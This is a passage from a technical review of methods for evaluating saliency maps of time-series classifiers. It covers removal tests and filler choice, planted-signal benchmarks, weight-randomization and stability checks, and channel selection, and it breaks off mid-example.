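CPD adds up every movement of the output, including jumps that happen only because the altered input is unrealistic, so a poor choice of filler can raise the CPD of any ranking. Jang and colleagues warn that the order of removal can also inflate it. Suppose four cells have effects of equal size on the log-odds, two of +2 and two of −2, and the probability starts at 0.50. Removing the two positive cells and then the two negative ones takes the probability through 0.12, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, for a total movement of 0.96. Alternating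 between positive and negative cells takes it through 0.12, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.50, for a total of 1.52. Both orders agree with the map, since all four scores are the same size. Jang and colleagues therefore say that nobody should use the signs of the scores to arrange the order.

### Tests that resemble the method they judge

Many attribution methods work by removing inputs, so a removal test can repeat a method's own calculation. Löffler and colleagues warn that faithfulness tests implicitly favour methods that match them. For example, a test that replaces connected stretches of a time series favours methods that score connected stretches.

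Chung and colleagues built an explainer from the two operations of the test. It scores a part of the signal by how much the probability rises when they insert that part and falls when they delete it. With pieces of time and frequency as the parts, the version that combines both operations had an average faithfulness of 0.154 over nine datasets, against 0.146 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. The standard deviations between classifiers were 0.08 and 0.06, so the lead is too small to mean much, even though the explainer has the advantage of using the same operations as the test.

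#### GRAIL under two kinds of removal

Menadjiev and colleagues dealt with this problem openly by scoring every method on two versions of a test. Both versions remove one unit at a time, such as one wave of a heartbeat. The realistic version generates a plausible replacement, while the simple version splices in values without making them fit the rest of the signal. Their measure is the rank correlation between the units' scores and the model's responses, rather than a deletion curve. A correlation of 1 means that the map ranks the units in the same order as the model's responses do, and −1 means that it ranks them in the reverse order.

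| Data | GRAIL, realistic | Integrated gradients, realistic | GRAIL, simple | Integrated gradients, simple | Best method, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.872 | −0.288 | −0.184 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.518 | 0.374 | 0.426 | 0.517 |
| ECGs with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.317 | 0.535 | 0.406 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensor | 0.864 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| Chip-factory sensor | 0.542 | 0.007 | −0.079 | 0.081 | 0.335 |

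On the synthetic data, one method is clearly better in each test, but which one depends on the filler used to replace the removed inputs. GRAIL is close to perfect under realistic removal and worse than chance under simple removal, while integrated gradients shows the opposite pattern.

The realistic version produces inputs that look more like real data, but it removes units with the same kind of generator that GRAIL uses to compute its scores. This favors GRAIL, just as the simple version favors methods that fill gaps with averages or zeros. A generator that was wrong about real heartbeats would introduce the same error into both the explanation and the test, so the error would not lower GRAIL's test score.

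Results on real data are mixed. Menadjiev and colleagues write that GRAIL still wins there under simple removal, but in their results at least one other method beats it on all four datasets. GRAIL's scores are clearly positive under both tests on the two ECG datasets, so its success there isn't only a product of its own generator. On the two industrial datasets, its advantage disappears under simple removal. The samples are small, with 20 to 30 series for every dataset except the heartbeats, which have 100.

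Two correct maps of the same model can fail each other's removal tests if they compare the recording with different fillers. In the earlier example of a missing heartbeat, the map that used zeros attributed the output entirely to the beat that was present, and the map that used a normal trace attributed it entirely to the missing beat. Each map passes a test that uses its own filler and completely fails a test that uses the other. Before concluding that a map is unfaithful, we should therefore check whether the test uses the same filler as the map.

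### Twenty-three fillers compared

Šimić and colleagues made the largest comparison of fillers for time series. They used five single-channel datasets: two of engine sounds, two of fetal ECGs and one from a chip factory. For each dataset, they used five kinds of neural network, with five trained copies of each. They tested 12 attribution methods, one of which gave random scores, with 23 fillers, two region sizes and both orders of removal, for a total of 27,600 removal runs per series.

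As a check, they ran the test on an untrained network, which has not learned to rely on anything in particular. Its combined score never exceeded 0.006 with any filler or method, while the trained network reached 0.45 with its best filler. The measure therefore doesn't give high scores when the network has learned nothing, but this check doesn't show whether it ranks good methods correctly.

The best filler turned out to depend on the network as well as on the data. These are the results for one of the fetal ECG datasets, with regions of 2.5%:

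| Network | Best filler | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | Zero or the series mean | 0.72 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | A copy of the stretch just before | 0.81 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | Readings copied from both sides | 0.77 |
| MLP (plain network) | Half the original value, half random noise | 0.83 |
| Vision transformer | Zero or the series mean | 0.77 |

Inception and ResNet are both convolutional networks with about 95% accuracy, yet they need different fillers for removed inputs. Šimić and colleagues infer that the right filler depends on which properties of the data a model has learned to use. If so, a generator trained only on the data could produce realistic fillers that fail to remove the information the model uses. For example, a realistic replacement for a stretch of heartbeat keeps its rhythm, so the replacement would not change the output of a model that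 uses only rhythm.

Three fillers did well in most settings: zero, the mean of the series, and a Laplace filter, which replaces each reading with the sum of its two neighbours minus twice the reading itself. These three may be similar in practice. Zero and the mean have identical scores in the detailed results, presumably because each series had been rescaled to a mean of zero, and the Laplace filter also gives values near zero wherever a series is smooth. Smoothing fillers did worst on average, because they remove the noise and keep the trend.

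Because different fillers can rank the methods differently, Šimić and colleagues recommend using several and averaging the ranks, with more weight for fillers that separate relevant from irrelevant regions well. In their example, feature ablation ranks first of four methods when the filler is random noise, but third when it is the series mean. Each filler's weight is the square of its best combined score. That score is 0.049 for noise and 0.451 for the mean, which gives weights of about 0.002 and 0.203. The ranking with the mean therefore almost entirely determines the average, and integrated gradients ranks first overall.

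This makes the result less dependent on one bad choice, but the reasoning is partly circular. A filler counts as suitable if some attribution method scores well with it, and suitable fillers are then used to decide which methods are good. A filler that an attribution method itself uses will therefore tend to look suitable. The most extreme fillers, a hundred times larger than any reading, were meant as examples of bad choices, yet they were among the best for the chip-factory data and scored very high for the plain networks. Šimić and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that these networks had learned a spurious pattern.

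Feature ablation, also called occlusion, ranked first overall and for four of the five kinds of network, but its calculation is almost exactly the same as the test's. GradCAM came close behind on the convolutional networks, and its result is more impressive because it doesn't remove any inputs. How well other methods did depended strongly on the network. For example, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a filler back through the layers, had an average rank of 1.8 out of 10 with ResNet and 8.1 with the vision transformer.

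LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs, did only slightly better than random scores. Šimić and colleagues advise against using either on raw time series. However, they used a software library's default settings, and both methods need many samples when there are hundreds of cells. The poor results may be partly due to too few samples rather than a flaw in what the methods try to measure.

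### The same problems in tables

Tabular data shares most of these difficulties. Shuffling a column can produce impossible rows, such as a heart rate that doesn't match the interval between beats. If one column raises the prediction and another lowers it, removing both together can cancel their effects. A test that replaces removed values with averages favours importance scores that were also computed using averages. The dispute about realistic fillers has an exact counterpart in the choice between marginal and conditional removal. Sarpong and Commey point out that conditional removal stays close to real data but requires estimating how the missing inputs depend on all the remaining ones.

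Estimating removed values is much harder for a time series than for a table. A model can fill in a missing age by predicting one number from a dozen others, but to fill in half a second of ECG, it has to generate 50 readings that are consistent with each other and join smoothly to the signal on both sides. Otherwise the signal jumps at the edge, and a network that detects spikes may respond to the jump. Tables don't have this problem because the order of their columns doesn't matter. Filling in the average is also safer for a table column than for a stretch of an unaligned series.

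Redundancy also affects tests on time series more. Because neighbouring cells are nearly identical, replacing single cells may change nothing until a whole stretch is gone, so the result depends on the size of the region the tester chose. The effects of replacing different cells are also more likely to cancel out, since removing 10% of a recording means replacing 30 cells at once.

Tables also allow more thorough tests. Twelve columns have only 4,096 subsets, so one can test every subset instead of relying on a single order of removal. Retraining is also more useful for tables, because LOCO drops the same variable for every patient and the loss in accuracy measures how much that variable adds to the others. ROAR removes different cells from each series, so the retrained model's accuracy does not show how much any particular reading contributed.

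## Testing saliency maps against planted signals

Removal tests have to alter the input, so their results depend on the filler values. If researchers knew in advance which cells a model relies on, they could compare a saliency map with those cells without altering the input. They rarely know this for real recordings, so they make their own data. They insert a pattern at a known place, train a model to recognize it, and check whether the map's highest scores fall on the pattern.

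Each artificial series is a sum x = n + f, where n is a background, such as random noise, and f is the planted signal, which is zero outside a chosen window. A mask of ones and zeros marks which cells lie inside the window. If only the planted signal differs between the classes, a model that labels new series correctly is probably using it.

Precision is the share of the marked cells that belong to the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern that the map marked. Suppose a series of 100 cells contains a pulse of 20 cells, and 15 of the map's 25 highest-scored cells lie in the pulse. Precision is then 15/25 = 0.60 and recall is 15/20 = 0.75. Marking more cells raises recall but usually lowers precision, so researchers compute both at every cut-off and report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). A perfect map scores 1, while a random one scores about 0.20 here, the share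 of cells in the pulse.

### Seventy datasets with 2,500 cells per series

Ismail and colleagues described their 2020 benchmark as the first to systematically compare saliency methods across several kinds of network on multivariate series. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps. They generated the backgrounds in seven ways, including plain noise, waves, and series that depend on their own past. In most datasets, they added 1 to the informative cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other.

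Combining ten layouts of the informative cells with the seven backgrounds gave 70 datasets. In some layouts the cells form a box, in the middle or at a position that changes from series to series. Other layouts imitate rare events, with a signal in most channels for a few time steps or in a few channels for most time steps. In two layouts the class depends on the position of the signal, not on its value.

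They tested ten saliency methods on a transformer, a convolutional network and two recurrent networks, and reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%. They also weighted precision and recall by the saliency scores, because a few cells often held most of a map's total saliency. If a map gives 0.9 to an informative cell and 0.1 to a noise cell, its plain precision is 0.5 but its weighted precision is 0.9.

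The maps often highlighted the right time steps but marked nearly every channel in them. If 5 of the 50 channels carry a signal at some step and the map marks all 50 equally, recall at that step is perfect but precision is only 0.1. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of saliency method. A high score on a noise channel isn't always an error in the map, since a network can learn to respond to noise.

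Ismail and colleagues also ran a removal test, masking the highest-scored cells and measuring the drop in accuracy. They drew the replacement values from the process that had generated the data, so the altered series stayed realistic. Even so, the removal test and the planted-signal test disagreed in this first benchmark, as the methods with the steepest drops in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

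The problem seemed to come from combining time and channels in the input. When a convolutional network for images received the whole series as a picture, its maps separated the informative cells from the others. A convolutional network for time series also gave readable maps when all the data formed one long channel, but not when the data had two or more channels. Ismail and colleagues left the mathematical reason open. They warned against routinely treating time series as images, because models often lose accuracy that way.

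### Temporal saliency rescaling and its cost

Since the maps were better at finding time steps than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any ordinary saliency method:

1. Compute the ordinary map of the series.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. The total is the relevance of that time step. Repeat this for every step.
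3. At each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero, compute the map again, and add up the changes. The total is the relevance of that channel at that step. Skip the other time steps and give their channels zero.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the score of each cell.

The scores measure how much the map changes when a reading is removed, not how much the model's output changes. If the ordinary map consists of plain gradients, a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs gets a rescaled score of zero for every reading, because its gradients are the same whatever the input values and the map never changes. Using gradient times input as the map would avoid this.

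The method needs many maps for a single explanation. With *T* time steps and *N* channels, the numbers are roughly as follows:

| Version | Extra maps | With 50 steps and 50 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Channels scored at every time step | *T* + *TN* | 2,550 |
| Channels scored at the top 10% of time steps | *T* + 0.1*TN* | 300 |
| The same, with channels in groups of five | *T* + 0.1*TN*/5 | 100 |
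| Time steps and whole channels scored separately | *T* + *N* | 100 |

This is manageable with gradients, but single-cell occlusion takes 2,501 model runs per map, so the full version would need more than six million runs.

The last version takes little computation but can assign importance to the wrong inputs. Suppose a model uses only the heart rate at hour 10 and the temperature at hour 40. Both hours and both channels are relevant, so multiplying their relevances also gives high scores to the heart rate at hour 40 and the temperature at hour 10. The full version avoids this because it scores the channels separately at each time step.

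Rescaling helped, but the maps were still far from perfect. For gradient maps of the convolutional network, the area under the weighted precision-recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 with the box in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 with the moving box. Rescaling did not improve SmoothGrad, probably because it adds random noise, so two of its maps differ even when nothing important has changed.

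Researchers still use the method for comparison. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, the method beat integrated gradients in a removal test on all five networks for hospital records, but only by 0.003 to 0.013. The paper's own method beat both on four of the five networks.

### Later planted-signal tests and a shared package

Later benchmarks made the planted signals harder to find. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which presents a method for interpretable classification, uses datasets with patterns of 16 time steps inserted into noise. One dataset also contains a conspicuous pattern unrelated to the class, so a map that highlights any striking shape loses precision. In another, a whole channel shifts slightly depending on the class, but the ground-truth mask omits this shift. If a network used the shift, a faithful map would score worse for showing it.

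*AnchorMoE* and *TimeSliver* (2026), another classification method, both use planted signals on synthetic data and removal tests on real data. This division is natural because real data have no mask, but the two kinds of test are never applied to the same maps, so any disagreement between their results could go unnoticed.

Most research groups have written their own data generators, which makes results hard to compare. Baer released the Python package xaitimesynth in 2026 to give them a common one. The user specifies a background and a pattern for each class, and the package generates the series and records a mask showing where the pattern is. In Baer's example, each series has 100 steps of noise. One class contains a pulse and the other a short burst of waves, and each pattern lasts 30 steps and is placed at random. The package doesn't compute saliency maps, but it can score maps from any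 method. Of the eight packages Baer compares, only xaitimesynth both generates synthetic time series and measures how well a map locates the planted signal.

The choice of measure still matters. The package's pointing game measure checks only whether the highest-scored cell lies inside the pattern, so a map that marks a single correct cell passes with a recall of just 1/30.

Baer warns that the generator may leave some other difference between the classes, such as more background variation in one than in the other. A model could then reach high accuracy from that difference while ignoring the planted signal. High accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the model uses the planted signal unless that signal is the only difference between the classes.

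### Removal tests that work for one class

An unexpected result on real data led to a direct comparison of the two kinds of test. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* applied removal tests to four existing datasets, with two networks, five saliency methods and several fillers. It used the degradation score, the average gap between removing the least and the most relevant cells first. These are the results for occlusion maps of one of the networks, InceptionTime, with a filler of zero:

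| Dataset | Average score | Class-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 |

For two classes, the adjusted score is the average minus half the difference between the classes. If the classes are equally large, this is the average score of the worse class. In FordA, one class therefore scored about 0.41 and the other about 0, so the test found almost nothing in half of the series. ElectricDevices has seven classes, and averaging over all pairs may understate the differences.

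The fillers with the best average scores often had the largest score differences between classes. The paper suggests that the networks associate the filler's value with one class, as in the earlier example of the flat line. It recommends reporting results for each class and using several fillers that push predictions towards different classes. It also cautions that its four datasets and two networks may not be representative.

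These results could mean that the maps are worse for one class, or that the test is worse at detecting good maps for that class. These datasets can't show which is true, because nobody knew where the evidence in each series was.

### Applying both tests to the same maps

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, then applied both kinds of test to synthetic series of 150 time steps. Each series has background noise with a standard deviation of 1 and one planted pattern at a random position. They used four patterns, where *A* is the height, *L* the length of the window and *t* the time since its start:

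| Pattern | Values inside the window |
|---|---|
| Level | *A* throughout |
| Pulse | A bell curve of height *A* and standard deviation *L*/6 |
| Sine | *A* sin(2π*t*/10) |
| Trend | *A* *t*/(*L* − 1), a straight rise from zero |

Both classes contain the same kind of pattern. In four datasets, the pattern lasts 60 steps in both classes, but its height is 2 in class 1 and 1 in the other class. In the other four, its height is 2 in both classes, but it lasts 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in the other class. Each dataset has 1,000 series for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

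They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90% except for InceptionTime on pulses of different heights, where it was 72%. They then explained the predictions for all 300 test series with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

For the planted-signal test, they rescaled AUC-PR so that a random map gets 0 whatever the length of the pattern:

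(AUC-PR − share of planted cells) / (1 − share of planted cells).

For the removal test, they computed the degradation score with two fillers, zeros and random noise like the background. They replaced cells one at a time, up to the number of cells in the pattern.

Planted-signal scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, and more than twice as high in the datasets of sine waves with different heights and pulses with different lengths. Removal scores were higher for class 0 in six of the eight. The two tests agreed most closely on the two datasets with level patterns, where both produced fairly low scores that differed less between classes.

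Baer and colleagues also checked whether individual maps that did well on one test did well on the other. The average rank correlation between the two scores, calculated separately for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. For sine waves of different heights, it was −0.18 in class 0 and 0.112 in class 1. They conclude that a removal test does not reliably show whether a map has located the pattern that separates the classes.

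The correlations are weaker evidence for this than the reversal between classes. If all the maps in a class are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and the correlation will be low even if both tests measure the same thing. The reversal doesn't have this problem because it is based on averages over many series.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only simple series with one channel and one short pattern. They used two networks and three general-purpose saliency methods, none of them designed for time series. They also assumed that a good map should cover the whole pattern, although a model may need only part of it.

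### Why the tests might disagree

A model can recognize a raised stretch from the jump at either end and ignore the cells in between. A faithful map then marks only the edges, so its recall is low. If the stretch has 60 cells and the map marks four of them and ranks the rest at random, its rescaled score is only about 0.14. Baer and colleagues suggest that the maps mainly marked edges in the level datasets. They think this also explains the low removal scores there, because replacing single cells does little to hide a jump. But the two tests largely agreed on those datasets, so edges alone do not explain the reversal on the other datasets.

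The masks also include cells with hardly any signal. The sine wave is exactly zero at every fifth step. A third of a pulse's window lies more than two standard deviations from its peak, where the pulse has less than 14% of its full height. A higher pulse stands out from the noise in more cells. In a 60-step window, a pulse of height 1 exceeds 0.5 in 23 cells, and a pulse of height 2 does so in 33. The mask has 60 cells in both cases, so even a perfect detector of visible signal would score better on class 1.

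Class 0 poses a deeper difficulty because its series contain a weaker or shorter version of the pattern in class 1, so the pattern may count as evidence for class 1. If a model predicts class 1 whenever it finds enough of the pattern, every cell of the pattern in a class 0 series makes the prediction of class 0 less certain. A faithful map would give these cells negative scores, but the planted-signal test would treat this as an error because the mask marks only where the classes differ, not how the model uses the difference.

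This could explain why class 1 did better on the planted-signal test, but not why class 0 did better on the removal test. For the same simple model, erasing the pattern from a class 0 series would only make the class 0 prediction more certain, so the removal test should have little to measure. The real networks must have used something other than the pattern, or the alterations to the series disrupted their predictions.

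One possible explanation is a shortcut of the kind Baer later warned about. Baer and colleagues rescaled the series before training, apparently each to a standard deviation of 1. A higher pattern adds more variation, so rescaling shrinks the noise around it more. For level patterns, the background noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.90 in class 0 and 0.71 in class 1. A network could therefore recognize the class partly from the smoothness of the background, which lies outside the mask. Replacing background cells with zeros would make a class 0 series smoother and more like class 1, so the removal test would show a large effect for class 0. Replacing them with noise should have the opposite effect, yet class 0 also did better on most datasets with ResNet and a noise filler. The shortcut could therefore be at most part of the explanation, and nobody has tested it.

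The removal test measures sensitivity, which includes the network's reaction to the filler. When the patterns differed in length, Baer and colleagues replaced 30 cells in a class 0 series but 60 in a class 1 series, so some of the difference between the classes may come from the number of cells replaced.

None of this shows which test was right about the maps. A planted-signal test checks whether a map highlights the inputs that contain the signal, while a removal test is meant to check whether it highlights the inputs the model uses. A map that does one of these well can still score low on the test for the other.

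### Taking the expected scores from the model

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) objects that nobody can be sure a model has learned the pattern in its training data. If a map misses the pattern, either the map or the model could be at fault. The paper discusses using models that add up a separate term for each input. These terms provide the expected scores, so any error must come from the explanation. But these models are simple, and saliency methods exist mainly to explain complicated ones.

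In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) criticize both comparing explanations with expected scores and testing a model's sensitivity, and propose a measure that relies on neither.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) keep the planted parts but measure how much each one matters to the model. They start with drawings of birds made up of parts such as wings and a tail. The distance from the bird's centre to each point along its outline gives a time series of up to 1,251 steps. To find the expected score of the wings, they delete the wings from the drawing, trace the new outline and measure how much the model's output falls. The altered series still describes a bird, so they don't need to fill a gap with zeros or noise.

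Their time-series classifier was poor, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63 out of 1. They argue that this doesn't matter, because the expected scores describe what the model does, right or wrong. The table shows how closely the maps matched those scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| RISE, which hides many random stretches | 0.522 |
| LIME | 0.442 |
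| T-SHAP, two versions that score stretches | 0.424 and 0.386 |
| KernelSHAP on single time steps | 0.007 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP did badly because it treats every time step as independent, and perhaps because they gave it a small set of replacement values.

The expected scores come from removing one part at a time, so they share a weakness of occlusion. If either the wings or the tail would be enough for the prediction, both get an expected score of zero. Shapley values divide the credit between the two, so they would look wrong by comparison.

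The same study's results for tables show how strongly the definition of the expected score can favour one method. There, a column's expected score is the change in output when its value falls by one hundredth of its range. A gradient measures almost exactly this, and plain gradients reached a similarity of 0.980, while the next best method reached 0.784.

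## Stability checks and comparisons between kinds of explanation

Some stability checks change something that should have a predictable effect on a faithful saliency map, such as the model's weights or the order of its channels, and compare the maps before and after. These checks need neither the filler values that removal tests depend on nor the artificial data that planted signals require.

### Randomizing the model's weights

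*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a check for image classifiers that replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and tests whether the saliency map changes. A heartbeat classifier with random weights can no longer recognize an abnormal heartbeat, so a map that reflects the network should change too. A method that simply coloured each reading by its distance from the average would fail this check, because it would still highlight the QRS spike.

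Löffler and colleagues applied this randomization test to time series. They randomized a network's layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and measured how similar each new map was to the original. They tested nine methods on two convolutional networks and six datasets. Maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP changed as they should. Three other methods often still gave maps similar to the originals after randomization: guided backpropagation, which suppresses negative gradients; Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in shares. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same for images.

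Failing the check counts against a method, but the data can also cause a failure. If a recording is flat apart from one spike, even a random network responds mainly to the spike, so a faithful map would barely change when the network is randomized. Löffler and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Yona and Greenfeld showed that the check's results depend on the data, so they use it alongside five others.

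Passing the check is weak evidence because a method that gives random scores would also pass. KernelSHAP passed, although Šimić and colleagues found it only slightly better than random scores in their removal tests. Computing the map twice with the same weights would show how much of the change comes from sampling.

### Small changes to the input

Another common check adds a little noise to a series and measures how much the map changes. Löffler and colleagues found that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME gave unstable maps, while GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, LRP and KernelSHAP were more stable. Guided GradCAM and LRP had done badly when the weights were randomized, which is compatible with this result because a map that depends little on the model can also change little under noise. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) gives an example in which a map that changes after noise is added is preferable to one that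 stays identical, because the changing map agrees better with the known location of the signal.

Noise may also change what the model itself responds to. A faithful map must then change too, so Löffler and colleagues recommend studying the robustness of the map and the model together.

The stability of an explanation also depends on whether it scores time steps, frequencies or the differences between readings. Rezaei and Liu compared the three using an InceptionTime network on FordA, a set of engine recordings. The instability of integrated gradients, in ten-thousandths, was 13.2 for time steps, 1.0 for frequencies and 26.1 for differences. The classifier's own instability was 1.7, 2.2 and 13.2 respectively. Changes in the classifier's stability therefore can't explain why the explanations were more stable with frequencies, but they may explain some of the added instability with differences.

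Another check compares a method's maps for the most likely and least likely classes, which should differ because the evidence for each class should differ. Löffler and colleagues found the largest differences with GradCAM, while integrated gradients and guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both classes. They warn that this check means little unless the method is also faithful.

### Overlapping windows

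Many systems cut a long recording into overlapping windows and classify each one. A reading in the overlap gets a score from each window that contains it, and one might expect those scores to agree. Balestra and colleagues simulated this in the experiment described earlier, which placed the same short recording at the start, middle and end of a longer window. They used five real single-channel datasets, covering power demand, wine, ECGs and sensor readings, and added three channels of random noise.

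Besides the rank correlation between maps (the agreement below), they measured recall, here the share of the recording's cells among the highest-ranked cells of the whole window. These are some of their results for one of the power demand datasets:

| Network | Method | Agreement | Recall (start) | Recall (middle and end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Feature permutation | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
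| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Transformer | Feature ablation | −0.05 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The most consistent maps in this table highlighted almost none of the recording. Balestra and colleagues explain that the LSTM relies mostly on the last time steps, so its maps highlight those steps wherever the recording is. The maps with the best recall ranked the cells in no consistent order. This isn't necessarily a fault, because when a map marks all the cells of a recording about equally, their exact order is due to chance.

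A faithful map sometimes has to differ between overlapping windows. Suppose a model outputs the highest value in its window, and two windows share a spike of 0.8. If that spike is the highest value in the first window, it gets all the credit there. If the second window also contains a spike of 1.0 outside the overlap, the 0.8 spike gets none. Balestra and colleagues accept that context can change the size of the scores and ask only that their relative order stay the same, but in this example every reading in the overlap scores zero in the second window, so there is no order to compare.

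### Reordered channels

The order of the channels carries no meaning, so each channel should keep its scores when the order changes. Balestra and colleagues swapped the channel that held the real recording with a noise channel, trained new networks on the swapped data, and compared the ranking of the scores within the recording before and after the swap. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation across the five datasets was 0.70 to 0.97 with the LSTM, 0.07 to 0.25 with a convolutional network, and 0.12 to 0.45 with a transformer.

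They conclude that the maps are not robust, but retraining the network is a more likely cause of the low agreement than the saliency method. A network's first layer has separate weights for each channel, so swapping those weights along with the channels leaves the outputs unchanged. Integrated gradients treats all inputs alike, so its scores would swap exactly too, provided that the filler values are also swapped. Low agreement therefore suggests that the second training run produced a network that works differently. Training two networks on the same unswapped data would show how much agreement to expect from retraining alone.

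The result is still useful to anyone who retrains a model regularly. An explanation of last month's model may not hold for this month's, even if both are equally accurate, as with the Rashomon effect in tabular data.

### AMEE and its referees

When several maps of the same series disagree, an analyst may want to know which method to use for that dataset. Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023), in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, rank the methods by how much their maps help to damage the accuracy of several classifiers, called referees. Their procedure, AMEE, has these steps:

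1. Train the referees on the original training data and keep the accurate ones.
2. Use each method's maps to replace the top 10% of every test series, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. Do this with each of four fillers.
3. Measure each referee's accuracy at every level and compute the area under the accuracy curve, where small is good, as in a deletion test.
4. For each combination of referee and filler, rescale the areas so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Average these numbers for each method.
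5. Rescale the averages in the same way and subtract them from 1.

The result is called Explanation Power. The best method in the comparison always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0, however small the difference between them. If, with one referee and one filler, methods A and B and a set of random scores give areas of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, their powers are 1, 0.5 and 0. Areas of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 would give the same powers, although both methods would then barely beat the random scores. Nguyen and colleagues describe the measure as comparable across datasets, but that holds only for a method's position relative to the others in the comparison.

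#### When the referees are not the model explained

AMEE uses different classifiers as referees because it is meant to find maps that are informative about the classes, which differs from being faithful to one model. For example, the earlier heartbeat model relies on a machine's hum between beats. If the referees rely on the QRS spike, replacing the stretches between beats barely affects them, so a faithful map of the model gets a low score, while an unfaithful map that highlights the spike gets a high one. To check faithfulness, an auditor would need to use the audited model as the only referee, which turns AMEE into an ordinary removal test.

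The ranking also mixes the quality of an explanation method with the quality of the classifier it explains, so a perfectly faithful map of a poor classifier would still rank low. Nguyen and colleagues compared maps computed from two classifiers, ROCKET and MrSEQL. On the datasets where ROCKET was more accurate, its LIME and SHAP maps also had higher Explanation Power. They see this as a sign that the measure works, which makes sense if the aim is to learn about the data.

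#### How well the ranking works

Nguyen and colleagues tested AMEE on ten synthetic datasets, each made from one channel of Ismail and colleagues' benchmark. They compared eight methods with random scores and the true mask of the planted signal. The true mask ranked first on nine datasets, and the random scores ranked last on all ten. On the hardest dataset, the true mask could rank sixth with a single filler and ranked second with a single referee, but it ranked first when all the fillers and referees were used.

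On the same hard dataset, GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, had a power of 0.73 but located the planted cells no better than random scores did (both had an F1 score of 0.21). Part of this gap may come from how the F1 score was calculated. It counted a cell as marked only if its rescaled score exceeded 0.5, so a map could rank the cells well and still have few above that threshold.

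On 15 real datasets, SHAP applied to ROCKET had the highest average power, 0.84, and ranked first on seven. Random scores beat at least one of the eight methods on 12 of the 15, so they are worth including in any such comparison.

### Choosing channels from saliency maps

Averaging saliency maps over time and over all series gives one score per channel. *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) uses these scores to decide which channels to keep. The data come from videos of people doing the military press, an overhead weightlifting exercise. The 50 channels record the horizontal and vertical positions of 25 body parts, and the classifier has to tell correct lifts from three kinds of faulty ones.

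They explained a transformer called ConvTran with SHAP and with feature ablation, dividing each channel into ten segments. In their synthetic tests, using segments had made SHAP faster and more accurate. With a ResNet, for example, the time fell from 27 minutes to 32 seconds, and SHAP's average precision in locating the planted signal rose from 0.175 to 0.544. On the exercise data, SHAP and feature ablation selected the same eight channels, in a slightly different order.

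Serramazza and colleagues then retrained five classifiers on different selections of channels. The table gives the best accuracy from five training runs.

| Classifier | 8 channels from maps | 8 chosen by an expert | 14 from another selection method | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dResNet | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.573 | 0.504 |
| ResNet | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| ConvTran | 0.828 | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.831 |
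| MiniRocket | 0.810 | 0.769 | 0.791 | 0.805 |
| Rocket | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.836 | 0.823 |

Dropping 42 of the 50 channels made the data much smaller without seriously reducing any classifier's accuracy, which is a practical success. The two ResNets made the large gains, but they did badly with all 50 channels and might have improved with many other small sets of channels. ConvTran, which supplied the maps, did not improve. Retraining on eight random channels would show how much of the benefit comes from using the scores to choose channels.

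High accuracy after retraining is also weak evidence that the maps were faithful to ConvTran. Only three of the eight channels chosen from the maps were also chosen by the expert, yet the two selections gave similar accuracy. Body parts move together, so many different selections may contain enough information. Like LOCO, this test measures what new models can learn from the remaining data. The ranking also doesn't account for overlap between channels. The channels selected from it include the horizontal positions of both the right ankle and the right heel, which probably carry much the same information.

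### Comparing a map with a ranking of channels

An analyst who has a saliency map of cells and a separate ranking of whole channels can't tell which explains the model better by comparing their raw scores. Cells and channels differ in size and redundancy, and adding up the cell scores doesn't make the two sets of scores comparable.

A fairer comparison removes the top-ranked units of each kind and measures the effect against random removal of the same kind and size. Suppose a series has ten channels of 100 readings each, and the removals lower the model's output as follows:

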